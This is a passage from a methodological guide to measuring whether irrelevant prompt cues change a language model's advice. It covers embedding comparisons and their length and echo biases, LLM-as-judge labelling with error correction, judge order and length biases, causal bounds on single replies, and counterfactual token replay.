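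An effect this large can create a false finding. An earlier study by Liu reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments hardly did. To test whether comment length could explain this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and periods. The substitutes reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

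Some embedding models seem largely free of length bias. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no strong link between length and any component of the embeddings it used. But the bias is hard to predict, because BGE's similarities rose steeply with length on Reddit and barely changed on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Evaluators therefore have to check for length bias on the replies they are studying.

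The same substitution would work for a cue. The evaluator collects a large pool of extra neutral replies, picks one to match the length of each cued reply, and compares these substitutes with the original neutral set. If the substitutes are about as far from that set as the cued replies were, length alone could explain the result. The evaluator could also compare only replies of similar length. But if the cue makes replies longer by adding substance, such as two extra warnings, both methods would remove part of the influence that the evaluator wanted to measure.

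A popular correction can reverse the effect being measured. Researchers sometimes subtract the average embedding from every text to remove what all the texts have in common, then rescale each result to length 1. Liu and Shu tried this on data from a well-known experiment in which writers who received an idea from an AI produced stories that were more alike. All three embedding models showed the original effect, but after the correction all three showed the opposite. The AI-assisted stories lay close to the average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling magnified their small random differences. The same error could make a cue that led to more conventional advice appear to make the advice more varied.

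Echoed words may be the most common problem in tests of cues. If a prompt includes "my gut says yes", the reply may well begin "It's great that your gut says yes", which would not appear in a reply to the neutral prompt. The echo shows that the model responded to the remark, but the advice after it may be the same. The heart-disease study by Rauba and colleagues faces this risk, because one of its supposedly irrelevant edits changed the patient's name, and every sample reply in the paper calls the patient John. A reply that gave the same advice but called the patient Maria would still have a different embedding.

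Names are easy to fix, because the evaluator can replace each one with "the patient" before embedding the replies. Removing an echoed sentence is riskier, because a sentence like "Your gut says yes, so hand in your notice" contains both the echo and the influence, and deleting it would hide the most important change in the reply. A safer check is to add the echo to neutral replies. The evaluator takes two sets of these, puts "It's great that your gut says yes" at the start of every reply in one set, and measures the distance between the two sets. This shows how much of the original distance the echo could produce by itself.

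### Measuring along a stance axis

Instead of comparing whole embeddings, an evaluator can look only at the direction that separates one recommendation from the other. They write pairs of short replies that match in everything except whether they favor opening the bakery, and average the differences between their embeddings:

w = average of [e(for) − e(against)],

where e is the embedding of a text. The score of a new reply is w · e(reply), which is higher for replies that lie further toward the "for" side. The average score of the cued replies minus that of the neutral replies is then a directional shift, and shuffling the replies provides a p-value as before.

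Blair and colleagues tested a more sophisticated version of this idea. For each topic, they used participants' votes to learn a projection that reduced each sentence-T5-XL embedding to 20 numbers and placed people close to the statements they approved of. This raised accuracy from 65.2% to 77.6% on the real statements and from 48.3% to about 81% on the rewritten ones. The original embeddings therefore did contain the opinion, but their cosine similarity mostly reflected other features of the text. With about 50 labelled comparisons, the projection did better than a version of the embedding model retrained on thousands of invented opinions. Projecting onto a single axis gives a clear direction but is somewhat less accurate than using 20 numbers.

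The axis will measure whatever separates the example texts. If all the favorable examples are warm and all the unfavorable ones are cool, a friendly warning will score as encouragement. The examples should therefore include warm replies that advise against the bakery and cool ones that support it. The evaluator should also check the scores on texts not used to build the axis.

Other remedies change how the embedding treats opposites in general. Cao gives more weight to the embedding components that best distinguish a paraphrase from a negation, without changing the embedding model. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains an embedding model on examples of negation and hedging, which would help with advice, where "this will work" and "this might work" are different recommendations. Sparacino and colleagues also retrained a model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and cut its rate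 of wrong-side arguments from 39.7% to 2%. On another dataset, however, the share of arguments on the right side of the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. That matters less when every reply is about the same bakery, but a model so focused on "for" and "against" might miss a change in which risks the replies mention. An existing model designed to recognize stance also did worse than an ordinary one in the comparison by Blair and colleagues, averaging 58.5% on the real statements while sentence-T5-XL averaged 65.2%.

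### Checking several embedding models

In the main role experiment by Rauba and colleagues, which used OpenAI's embedding model ada-002, none of the medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. When they repeated the experiment with three other embedding models, all four medical roles had a significant effect with each model. An evaluator who used only ada-002 would have concluded that "Act as a doctor" makes no detectable difference. The comedian and the child had the largest effects with the other three models, so the choice of embedding model changed the ranking of strong and weak cues less than it changed whether a weak cue was significant.

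Small effects are especially sensitive to the choice of embedding model. In one simulated news market in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), lightly edited AI imitations raised the similarity of articles by 0.001 on the main measure, indistinguishable from zero. With two other embedding models, the increases were 0.007 and 0.004, both clearly above zero. An evaluator should choose the embedding models before seeing the results, or report the results from all of them. Otherwise, it is easy to keep whichever model gives the more interesting result.

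Agreement between embedding models is weaker evidence than it appears, because they share many faults. In Cao's polar bear example, all nine models failed to rate the paraphrase above the negation. Evaluators can learn more by testing the whole procedure on changes they have made deliberately. For example, they could take 40 neutral replies about the bakery and rewrite 20 of them to urge the user to go ahead, changing as few words as possible. If the test can't tell the two sets apart, its failure to find an effect of "my gut says yes" is very weak evidence that there is none. They could then rewrite another 20 to sound warmer while giving the same advice. If the test flags those as well, a significant result for the gut feeling could reflect only a change of tone.

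## Comparing answers with a language model as judge

An evaluator can tell a judge to ignore a friendlier tone, which isn't possible with an embedding model. The evaluator can also ask the judge whether a reply about the bakery urges the user to go ahead. The resulting label shows which way the reply leans, which an embedding distance can't show. But the judge adds a new source of error, because it is itself a language model and irrelevant cues can influence it too.

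Evaluators use a judge to label each reply separately, to compare a neutral reply with a cued one side by side, or to propose features that differ between two sets of replies. They then test any proposed features on further replies.

### Labelling replies one at a time

If the judge labels each reply separately, the evaluator first defines each label. "Endorses the plan" might include a reply that recommends resigning now but exclude one that recommends trying a market stall first. The evaluator then gives the judge the neutral and cued replies one at a time in random order, without revealing which prompt produced each. The shift is the difference in endorsement rate between the neutral and cued replies, and shuffling replies between the two groups gives a p-value, as with embeddings.

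Hiding from the judge which version of the question produced a reply is called *blinding*. A judge shown the cue "my gut says yes" may read flattery into the reply, so it should see the neutral version of the question next to every reply. The reply can still reveal the cue by quoting it. Replacing the quoted words with a placeholder doesn't help if the placeholder appears only in cued replies. Blinding is easier with opposed cues, such as "my gut says yes" and "my gut says no". Replies to both may mention a gut feeling, so the placeholder doesn't reveal which cue was used.

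To check the blinding, the evaluator can ask the judge to guess which prompt produced each reply. If there are equal numbers of replies from two prompts, correct guesses about half the time suggest that the blinding worked. A higher rate is ambiguous, because the judge may have relied on an echo of the prompt or only on a difference in the advice. Reading some of the correctly guessed replies should help to show which it was.

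Labels assigned to each reply separately are easy to average and to check against human labels, but they are coarse. Two replies labelled "weighs both sides" may still differ in how much they stress the risks, and a judge that compares them directly is more likely to detect the difference.

### Comparing two replies side by side

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), used side-by-side comparison to study the effect of users' names on replies. The researchers took real first messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and generated new replies as if the users had different names. They collected 1.1 million messages, sorted many of them into 66 tasks, and tested six models that are now old, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. GPT-4o judged the replies.

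For each message, the judge received one reply generated for a woman's name and one for a man's, without labels showing which was which. It then chose one of three statements: that giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, that the opposite assignment would be, or that neither would. Suppose one reply recommends nursing and the other recommends becoming a doctor, and the judge chooses the statement that recommending nursing to the woman would be the stereotype. The pair counts as a *forward* stereotype if the nursing reply was generated for the woman's name, and as a *reverse* stereotype if it was generated for the man's.

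The result is the forward rate minus the reverse rate. Eloundou and colleagues explain the subtraction using the example of a request for projects in "ECE", which the model sometimes took to mean education and sometimes engineering. If it chose each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name, then by chance the woman would get education projects and the man engineering projects in a quarter of the pairs, and the reverse would happen in another quarter. Counting only forward stereotypes would give a rate of up to 25% for a model that ignored names, while the net rate would be zero.

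The same form of question works when the answer is a gut feeling. If the judge rates the cued reply as more encouraging in 30% of pairs, the neutral reply as more encouraging in 10%, and finds no difference in the rest, the net shift is 20 percentage points.

The researchers had to hide from the judge, GPT-4o, which reply belonged to which group. When their first prompts identified the groups, GPT-4o labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They also replaced the user's name with "[NAME]" wherever a reply repeated it. They removed refusals and compared refusal rates separately, because a model sometimes refuses one request and answers an identical one by chance, and the judge tended to label that as bias too.

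GPT-4o also favored an answer option because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then took the *smaller* of the two probabilities for each verdict and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Suppose a judge compares bakery replies X and Y:

| | X more encouraging | Y more encouraging | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shown first | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Y shown first | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
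| Smaller value | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rescaled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

This judge mostly picks whichever reply comes first. A plain average would give "no difference" a probability of 0.25, while the stricter rule gives it 0.50. The stricter rule makes it harder to declare a difference, so it probably misses some real ones.

For every model, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs on a random sample of chats. The rate varied widely between tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% when users asked for a story, though no other model reached 1% on any task. Across tasks, GPT-4o-mini's reverse rate was about a tenth of its forward rate, so chance explains little of the forward count.

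With GPT-4o-mini, the rates were roughly twice as high when ChatGPT had stored the name in its Memory feature as when it read the name from a profile the user had written. The researchers also tested four models before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards preferred replies. Bias ratings were roughly 3 to 12 times higher at that stage, which serves as a positive control because it shows that the judge could detect a larger difference.

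The rate of below 0.1% includes only differences that the judge classified as harmful stereotypes. A name could change a reply's length or vocabulary without affecting this rate, so names may have influenced more than 0.1% of replies.

### Finding features nobody specified

Eloundou and colleagues used the judge to generate hypotheses about such differences. They showed GPT-4o seven messages at a time, each with two replies labeled as coming from "Model A" and "Model B". GPT-4o listed differences that recurred across the messages, using at most six words for each. It then merged duplicates and turned each difference into a question such as "Which response uses simpler language?" It answered every question for every pair of replies in the full set, again in both orders. The researchers kept the differences that passed a significance test with a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual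 threshold by the number of differences tested.

On 100,000 messages, GPT-4o picked the reply to the woman's name as the simpler one 52.1% of the time, counting ties as half. A figure of 50% would mean no difference. In stories, it picked the reply to the woman's name as more likely to use female pronouns for the main character 52.7% of the time. The standard error on 100,000 pairs is at most about 0.16 points, so a gap of 2.1 points is very unlikely to be chance, though it is far too small for any user to notice.

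The published algorithm draws its groups of seven from the same pool that it later labels. This probably matters little with 100,000 messages, but an evaluator with fewer replies needs to propose features on one part of the data and test them on another. Among 40 replies about a bakery, a judge can almost always find some trait that happens to be more common on one side, and testing that trait on the same 40 replies would just find the same chance difference again.

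Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, look for features in one story at a time instead of in pairs of stories. A language model lists each character's traits and splits compound ones, so that "engages in conversation casually and appears laid-back" becomes "conversational" and "laid-back". An embedding model merges near-duplicates, and a significance test checks whether each trait's frequency differs between demographic groups. In 50 stories that the researchers checked by hand, the language model found 99% of the traits they identified, and 93% of the traits it listed were correct.

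Pan and colleagues' last step removes traits that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for a woman. Tests of cues need a similar filter, because "mentions a gut feeling" would top the list of differences for the bakery without showing whether the advice changed. They use a looser significance threshold than OpenAI, requiring a p-value below 0.05 for each trait. At that level, testing 1,000 traits with no real difference would produce about 50 false positives.

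### Agreement with people and with other judges

Eloundou and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate up to 50 pairs of replies for each kind of stereotype, then correlated the average human rating with the judge's. A correlation of 1 means the two ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The researchers repeated this with judges from other model families, including the two below.

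| Stereotype | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian–White | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black–White | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Hispanic–White | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

GPT-4o's ratings matched human ratings well on gender and less well on race. In one case, two users asked who the fastest man alive is, and the reply to Holly named the Flash, a comic-book hero, while the reply to Khadijah named the sprinter Usain Bolt. GPT-4o gave this a stereotype rating of 0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the human average was −0.04. Agreement on which reply used simpler language was also weak, at 0.48, so the 52.1% figure may not describe a difference people would recognize. For this reason, Eloundou and colleagues present the feature search as a proof of concept.

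Even the 0.86 correlation for gender provides little evidence about how often GPT-4o errs on pairs from ordinary chats, which make up nearly all the data. GPT-4o rates almost all of those pairs near zero, but for the comparison with people, the researchers chose pairs that cover its whole range of ratings. The correlation therefore shows that GPT-4o and people broadly agree when ratings vary widely.

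The paper concludes that judges from other families did not agree with people substantially more. That holds for gender, but Llama's correlation on the Hispanic–White pairs was twice GPT-4o's. The gap is uncertain because there were only 43 of these pairs, but it is large enough to matter to an evaluator choosing a judge.

A second judge from another model family is useful mainly when it disagrees with the first. If one finds a shift of 15 points and the other finds none, at least one is wrong about these replies, and the evaluator knows which replies to read. Agreement is weaker evidence, as it is with embedding models, because judges share biases such as favoring the first answer. A judge may also favor text from its own family. This is less serious here than in comparisons between models, because the same model wrote both the neutral and the cued replies, but it would still distort the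 result if the cue moved the replies toward or away from the judge's own style.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports results from the same test on more than 600 messages, chosen because GPT-4o-mini's replies to them showed high rates of bias. The user first gives a name in greeting and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.0093, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.0072 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.0101, and the differences were not statistically meaningful. OpenAI divides the raw result by ten because it considers these messages about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating everyday bias. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.6 also includes the evaluation.

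GPT-4o still judged the replies from GPT-5.5 Instant. Keeping the same judge makes scores from different years easier to compare, but people checked its ratings on replies from much older models. The messages have a similar limitation, because GPT-4o-mini's successors may produce stereotypes in response to different requests than it did.

### How judge errors distort a shift

A judge that labels whether replies endorse the bakery plan can miss an endorsement or label another reply as one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true endorsements it labels as endorsements, and its *specificity* is the share of other replies it labels as non-endorsements. An endorsement is "true" if careful human readers would recognize it under the same instructions, so the evaluator still doesn't need to know whether the user should open a bakery.

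If the true endorsement rate is θ, the judge will on average report

judged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose that the cue raises true endorsement from 40% to 60%, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The judged rates are

neutral: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48

cued: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62.

A true shift of 20 points appears as 14 because the judge's errors multiply it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as *Youden's J*, which is 0.70 here. As long as J is positive and the judge's error rates are the same for both sets, the errors shrink the shift but can't create or reverse one.

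The danger is a cue that changes the error rates. Suppose that "my gut says yes" leaves true endorsement at 40% but makes the replies warmer, and that the judge mistakes some of this warmth for endorsement. (Whether warmth should itself count as sycophancy is a separate dispute.) If specificity falls to 0.65 for the cued replies, their judged rate is

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.57.

The judge's results then show a rise of 9 points, from 48% to 57%, even though the advice hasn't changed. Collecting more replies would only make this false result more statistically significant.

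### Correcting the errors with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true rate:

θ = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the judged rate of 62%, this gives (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.60, the true value. To use the formula, the evaluator must estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration sample* of replies that both people and the judge have labelled.

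The calibration sample must include replies from both conditions, with separate estimates for each. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the calibration sample as in the replies under study, and a change of tone violates that assumption. If the evaluator estimated specificity only on neutral replies and applied 0.80 to the warmer cued ones, the corrected cued rate would be (0.57 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 ≈ 0.53, and the false shift would grow from 9 to 13 percentage points. With the cued replies' own specificity of 0.65, the formula returns the correct rate of 0.40.

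Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse failure in real data. Two judges graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and Fiedler could check the grades because the questions had known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points lower with one judge and 11.5 points lower with the other. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points lower, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

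Both judges were far better at grading Qwen than Gemma. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler therefore advises reporting J for each set of answers and the difference between the two, all with confidence intervals. A similar J in both sets isn't enough to justify a shared correction. On mathematics questions, that correction produced a false difference even though the gap in J was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

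Separate calibration takes many human labels. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 replies from each condition, and people label another 200 from each. With the true rates of 40% and 60% and the error rates from the first example, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a margin of error of roughly 12 points on the corrected 20-point shift. Using only the human labels on those 400 replies would give a more precise estimate, with a margin of about 10 points.

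Lee and colleagues calculate that the correction can improve on human labels alone only if the judge is more than about 85% accurate, assuming unlimited judged replies and equal accuracy on both kinds of reply. The required accuracy rises as the true rate moves away from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met this requirement, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

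Fiedler's results favor another estimator, called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all replies − judge's rate in sample).

Suppose people find endorsement in 58% of the sampled cued replies, while the judge's rate is 61% for the same sample and 62% for the full set. With λ = 0.67, the estimate is 58 + 0.67 × 1 ≈ 58.7%. A less accurate judge has a smaller λ, so the estimate is closer to the human rate. In the biology test, this method correctly identified Gemma as better, but it put the advantage at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. When J is very low, it is sensible to make a weaker claim or find a better judge.

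Evaluators often report only how frequently a judge agrees with people, which can hide a useless judge. If 95% of replies don't endorse the plan, a judge that never reports an endorsement agrees with people 95% of the time and has a sensitivity of zero. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

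That judge has a kappa of 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on one popular benchmark corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out.

### Cues that influence the judge

A judge can be influenced by an irrelevant remark in its prompt, just like the model it evaluates. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this with 100 pairs of explanations written by Reddit users and 100 pairs of short stories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each pair at temperature zero. The researchers added a sentence about each text to the prompt. For example, one sentence was "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" and the other claimed that Response 2 dated from 1950. They then swapped the two claims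 and changed nothing else.

The table shows how often each judge chose the first text.

| Judge and material | First text "new" | First text "old" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

Claims about who wrote an answer also affected the judges' choices. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when the prompt credited it to a human expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the credits were reversed. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was credited to a person and the second to a language model, and 61% of the time when the credits were reversed. None of the judges' written justifications mentioned the credits.

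Marioriyad and colleagues report a consistent preference for answers attributed to a human, then to a language model, then to an unknown source, but their data only partly support this ranking. With 100 pairs, a net change of five verdicts or fewer can't be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, even if every changed verdict went the same way, and half of the twelve comparisons behind the ranking show changes this small. The 30-point effect of the date would be significant however the individual verdicts changed. A date may be a fair consideration when judging a factual explanation, since knowledge improves, but it is harder to defend as a reason to prefer a story.

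These results are a strong reason to remove the cue from everything the judge sees. If the user's message shown to the judge includes "my gut says yes", the remark could make a cautious reply look unhelpful, and the labels would reflect the cue's effect on the judge as well as on the tested model. An evaluator can measure the effect on the judge directly by having it label the same set of replies twice, once beside the neutral message and once beside the cued one. Because the replies are identical, any systematic difference in the labels must come from the judge.

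### Order and length

When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order can affect the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and required them to pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models can also be inconsistent, particularly with long texts. In one dataset of *LongJudgeBench*, introduced by *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of pairs when the order was swapped.

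The direction of the bias varies too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that judges preferred the first answer on average, on every criterion and in every language. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second answer, choosing it in both orders for 794 of the 908 pairs on which its verdict depended on the order. Norman and colleagues measured only a slight order bias for the same model on a different benchmark, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge's published bias applies to a new set of answers.

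A judge can consistently favor one position, so repeating the judgment in the same order doesn't reveal the bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time, yet their rates of choosing the answer in one position were about 19 and 12 points away from an even split. If the cued answer always appeared in the judge's favored position, a cue with no effect would appear to have a large one. Showing every pair in both orders removes this error from the average, and allowing a verdict of "no difference" gives the judge an alternative to picking by position.

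Length is harder to deal with because the evaluator can't swap it. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. *PRIMEAPE*, however, looked separately at pairs that people had called a tie, and found that when the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Ties matter most in a test of cues, since a cue that lengthens the replies without changing the advice will produce many of them.

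The kind of extra text also matters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges on statements with an added clause that sounded authoritative but had no content. Many judges rewarded the clause, though they penalized obvious padding. The most advanced judges were close to neutral. A cue such as "I am a nurse" could easily lead a model to add such phrases, which a weaker judge might mistake for better advice.

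An evaluator can correct for length by estimating how much it alone changes the judge's scores. OpenAI does this for HealthBench, a test of health advice, by running several models at different levels of verbosity and fitting a straight line to the scores. It then subtracts 2.99 points, on a scale of 100, for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds the same amount for every 500 below. An evaluator could fit a similar line to neutral bakery replies of different lengths and apply it to both conditions. Like the length controls for embeddings, this can remove real influence, so the evaluator should report the shift with and without the adjustment.

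## Attributing a single answer to the cue

Suppose a user adds "my gut says yes" to the bakery question and gets a reply urging them to go ahead. An evaluator has found from thousands of replies that the model endorses the plan 60% of the time with the remark and 40% without it. But the user wants to know whether the remark influenced this one reply, and the model often endorses the plan without the remark.

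### What the two rates can show

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the *probability of necessity* as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a supposed cause, given that both did occur. In the bakery example, it is the probability that a reply endorsing the plan would not have done so if the user had left out the gut feeling. Endorsement rates alone generally can't determine this probability, but they can narrow its possible range.

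To see how, imagine fixing the random numbers that the software uses when it writes a reply. Each set of random numbers then leads to one definite reply with the cue and one without it. Take 100 equally likely sets, and let

- a be the number that lead to endorsement either way,
- b the number that lead to endorsement only with the cue,
- c the number that lead to endorsement only without the cue,
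- d the number that never lead to endorsement.

The two rates give a + b = 60 and a + c = 40, so b − c = 20. Neither a nor c can be negative, so b is between 20 and 60. The probability of necessity is b/60, the share of endorsing replies to the cued prompt that depended on the cue, so it lies between one third and one.

| | Fewest replies needed the cue | Most replies needed the cue |
|---|---|---|
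| Endorses either way (a) | 40 | 0 |
| Only with the cue (b) | 20 | 60 |
| Only without the cue (c) | 0 | 40 |
| Never endorses (d) | 40 | 0 |

Both columns produce exactly the same endorsement rates, so collecting more replies can't show which is closer to the truth.

The probability equals one third only if c is zero, that is, if the cue never turns a yes into a no. Tian and Pearl call this assumption *monotonicity*. Researchers sometimes adopt it just to get a single number, as *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) does for steps in a model's reasoning. The assumption isn't obviously true when the cue is a gut feeling. A model might sometimes respond to the remark by warning the user not to rely on instinct, and so advise caution when it would otherwise have been encouraging. If this happened with 5 of the 100 sets, b would be 25 and the probability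 would be 25/60, or about 42%.

For a cue that raises the rate from p₀ to p₁, the general limits are

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

The upper limit can be well below one. If the model endorses the plan 70% of the time without the cue and 90% with it, 30 of the 100 sets produce no endorsement without the cue. At most 30 of the 90 endorsing replies can therefore have needed the cue. The probability that a given endorsement needed it lies between 22% and 33%, so the evaluator can tell the user that the remark probably made no difference. If a cue more than doubles the rate, the lower limit is above one half, a threshold that Tian and Pearl note courts have often used to decide legal responsibility. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how knowing more about the causes at work can narrow the limits.

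### Replaying the same random draws

Another approach, *coupled sampling*, carries out the imagined experiment by removing the cue and rerunning the model with the same random numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) does this with the *Gumbel-max* method. At each step, the software adds a separate random number to the log-probability of every possible token and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this method selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The software saves the state of its random number generator at every step so that it can reproduce the numbers.

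Chatzi and colleagues edited a word partway through a model's reply, then regenerated the rest using the same random numbers. In a story by Llama 3 8B-Instruct, Captain Lyra finds a treasure that vanishes, and she sails away full of regret. When they renamed her Maeve, the story began the same way but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words. Because a harmless edit such as a new name can change how a story ends, an evaluator who replays a reply without the cue should also replay it with some harmless edits for comparison.

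Replays can reveal effects on individuals that don't show up in averages. Chatzi and colleagues also had the model invent census records, then switched each person's sex and regenerated what followed. The men and women in the original records had the same median income. Yet after the switch, most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose.

Usually, nobody has saved the random numbers used to generate a reply. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, reconstruct possible ones from the text by drawing, for each token, random numbers that would have made the model choose that token. Many sets of numbers fit the same reply, so the evaluator should repeat the process and report how often the advice changes. They used the method to study edits to a model rather than to a prompt. They altered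 GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. After the change, 54.6% named Rome and the rest still named Paris.

The verdict depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Under *inverse transform sampling*, another standard method, the software lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks whichever token lies at a single random point. Suppose the model answers the bakery question in one word:

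| | Open | Wait | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Without the cue | 40% | 20% | 40% |

With Gumbel-max, one third of the "Open" answers needed the cue. Inverse transform sampling also gives one third if the answers are ordered Open, Wait, Stay on the line. But if they are ordered Wait, Open, Stay, any point between 0.6 and 0.9 gives "Open" with the cue and "Stay" without it, so half of the "Open" answers needed the cue. The model and its answer rates are the same in all three cases.

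Chatzi and colleagues favor Gumbel-max because it has *counterfactual stability*, which means that a replay replaces a token only if the edit raised the new token's probability by a larger factor than the old token's. Ravfogel and colleagues add that Gumbel-max is the only option if each token has a fixed score plus independent random noise, an assumption they borrow from a 1927 model of human choice. These assumptions are sensible, but the answer rates can't confirm them. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel-max replays always make the observed token more likely than a fresh draw would. The replay results therefore tend to favor the conclusion that the token didn't need the cue.

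Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, is a version of Gumbel-max. For a program that uses this sampler, replaying the random numbers shows what it would have written without the cue. But a developer could switch to another sampler without changing how often the model gives each answer, and it would be odd if this changed how much the gut feeling was responsible for the advice.

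Long replies cause a further difficulty because, once the replay departs from the original, it applies the remaining random numbers to different sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues found that small differences in wording accumulate quickly, so the later part of a replay may be little better than a fresh sample.

Coupled sampling is easier to justify when the evaluator only wants to measure the average shift. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used it to compare different models, and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. Sharing random numbers changes which answers are paired, but not how often each model gives each answer. The same should apply to two versions of a prompt. For one-word answers with endorsement rates of 60% and 40%, the difference within each pair has a variance of 0.48 with independent sampling and 0.16 with Gumbel-max coupling, so the evaluator would need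 only a third as many pairs. The estimated shift would be right on average whichever sampler the software used.

### Scoring a fixed reply

*Input attribution* keeps the reply as it is and measures how its probability depends on each part of the prompt. The simplest version, *leave-one-out*, deletes the cue and scores the same reply again:

score = log P(reply | prompt + cue) − log P(reply | prompt).

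The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If it is −180 with the cue and −186 without it, the score is the difference, 6, which means the cue makes this exact reply about 400 times as likely. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) divides the score by the number of tokens, which makes long and short replies easier to compare.

Testing one cue takes two model calls, and testing each of n parts of a prompt takes n + 1. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs fewer calls for long prompts. It deletes random selections of sentences, records the probability of the reply each time, and fits a linear equation that predicts this probability from which sentences remain. Each sentence's weight in the equation is its score, and the fitting procedure sets most of the weights to zero. In one example, 32 random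 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation further. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores with smaller stand-in models, though these match the original model's scores less closely. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls it takes to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once. These reductions matter when the evaluator doesn't know which sentence to suspect, since leave-one-out already takes little computation for a single known cue.

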